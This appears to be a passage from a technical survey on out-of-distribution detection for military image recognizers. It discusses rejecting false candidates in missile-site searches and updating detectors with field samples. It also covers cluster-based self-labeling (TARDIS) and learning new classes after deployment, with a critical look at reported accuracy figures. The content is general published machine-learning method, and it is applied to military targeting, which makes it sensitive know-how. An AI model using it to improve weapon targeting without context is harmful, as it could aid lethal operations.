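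This is evidence for a reject class trained on ordinary terrain, since the network had seen none of the search area and still discarded nearly all of it. However, the country and the image provider were the same as in training. The number of candidates also ranged from 0.9 per 100 square kilometers in one inland map square to 6.2 in a coastal one, so a false-alarm rate measured in the inland square would have been a poor forecast for the coastal one.

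Accuracy also varied with the training region. A network trained only on Chinese sites reached 98.2% average accuracy on Chinese test images, while one trained on 2,209 sites worldwide reached 96.4% on worldwide images. The two test sets differ in difficulty, but Marcum and colleagues suggest building a separate recognizer for each region. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) later combined separate detections of a site's component objects.

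### Updating a recognizer in the field

The missile-site reviewers rejected about 2,060 false candidates in less than an hour. Each was a patch of real terrain that the network had misclassified as a missile site, and Marcum and colleagues propose feeding such cases back into training. A field update adds such previously unseen non-targets to the training negatives.

This works better than the endless variety of non-targets would suggest, because a deployed system meets only some of them. *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) starts with a detector trained on familiar images alone and adds unfamiliar ones as it meets them in use. It describes field data as a mixture,

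$$p_{\text{field}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,p(x\mid i) + \pi\,p(x\mid o),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar images, and $p(x\mid i)$ and $p(x\mid o)$ are the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar ones.

The mixture formula also suggests that a developer might need no labels. Suppose the developer treats everything from the field as a negative, including the few targets. The ideal network then learns the ratio

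$$\frac{p_{\text{field}}(x)}{p(x\mid i)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p(x\mid o)}{p(x\mid i)}.$$

This increases with the ratio the network would learn from a perfectly labeled set, so it ranks objects in the same order. In the earlier example, only one field object in 2,000 is a target, so the mislabeling hardly matters. The argument fails if targets in the field look different from those in training. The update would treat a camouflaged tank unlike any training tank as a new kind of clutter and train the network to reject it more strongly.

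#### A small library of field samples

Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment*, tested field updates on satellite scenes and on radar target recognition. Before deployment, they train the network for both accuracy and rejection. During deployment, they collect a small library of samples from the operating environment, adding and removing samples as they go, and use it to update the network.

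Each part alone improved detection of unfamiliar images, and combining them improved it further. Tens or hundreds of field samples "drastically" improved detection of the hardest unfamiliar images, which differ from the known classes only in fine detail. By contrast, 100,000 negative examples, mostly ships, barely helped Inkawhich's later radar classifier reject held-out vehicles. A few relevant examples may therefore help more than a large but poorly matched collection.

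Inkawhich and colleagues found that the results depended critically on the rules for adding and removing samples and on the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network. Labeling errors are more serious in a small library, since one mislabeled tank in a library of 100 is 1% of the negatives. In the street-scene experiment, Stable Diffusion sometimes generated another car where Ilyas and colleagues had asked for an unusual object. Left uncorrected, this would have put 1,307 cars into the unknown class, just under 8% of its labels. Restoring them to the car class raised average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

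#### Labels from the recognizer itself

Some methods avoid manual labeling by letting the current system sort its own field data. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) sets an energy cut-off from known images, uses it to split unlabeled field images into known and unknown, and updates the detector on that split. The system can't discover its own false alarms this way. If an unlisted howitzer passes as a target, the split puts it on the known side, and the update reinforces the mistake, which a person then has to correct.

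TARDIS, a 2025 method for satellite images, takes its labels from groups of similar images instead. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, leave the original network unchanged and proceed in four steps:

1. They run known images and unlabeled field images through the network and record its internal features.
2. They sort all the images into many small clusters by similarity.
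3. They label the field images in a cluster as familiar if known images make up at least a set share of it, 10% in their worldwide test, and as unfamiliar otherwise.
4. They train a simple classifier on these labels, which then scores new images.

The roughly 1,700 images fall into 360 clusters, about five per cluster on average, so a single known image is usually enough to label its whole cluster familiar. The labeling is in effect a distance rule, and an unlisted howitzer that shares a cluster with a library howitzer would be wrongly labeled familiar.

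Ekim and colleagues compared the classifier with one trained on the true labels. In ten of their 17 tests, the network was trained on nine types of land use and had to detect the tenth. The AUROC was 100% for sea and lakes, 97% for forest and 81% for rivers, compared with 100%, 99% and 87% with true labels. For highways it was 56%, barely better than chance, and true labels raised it only to 63%. The network's features didn't separate highways from the other types, which no labeling method could fix.

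The closeness to true labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because the field images in these tests were all unfamiliar and a method that labeled every image unfamiliar would have made no errors. The comparison with other detectors is also questionable. Ekim and colleagues report an average AUROC of 95% for TARDIS on the ten land-use tests, higher than any other detector's, but their figures for the individual tests average about 88%.

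They then ran TARDIS on 1,200 random satellite scenes from around the world, using a network that outlines farm fields. It flagged deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar, as hoped, but the scenes had no true labels to check against. They estimate that one graphics processor could screen mainland Africa in under four hours. The method needs a sizable sample of images from deployment and periodic reclustering.

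If analysts label what the system finds, a frequent confuser can be moved from the shared reject class into its own class. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that detect samples of unseen classes during use and, once someone has labeled them, learn each new class without retraining from scratch. A recognizer that kept mistaking one model of bulldozer for a tank could learn "bulldozer" as a separate class, with its own region of feature space.
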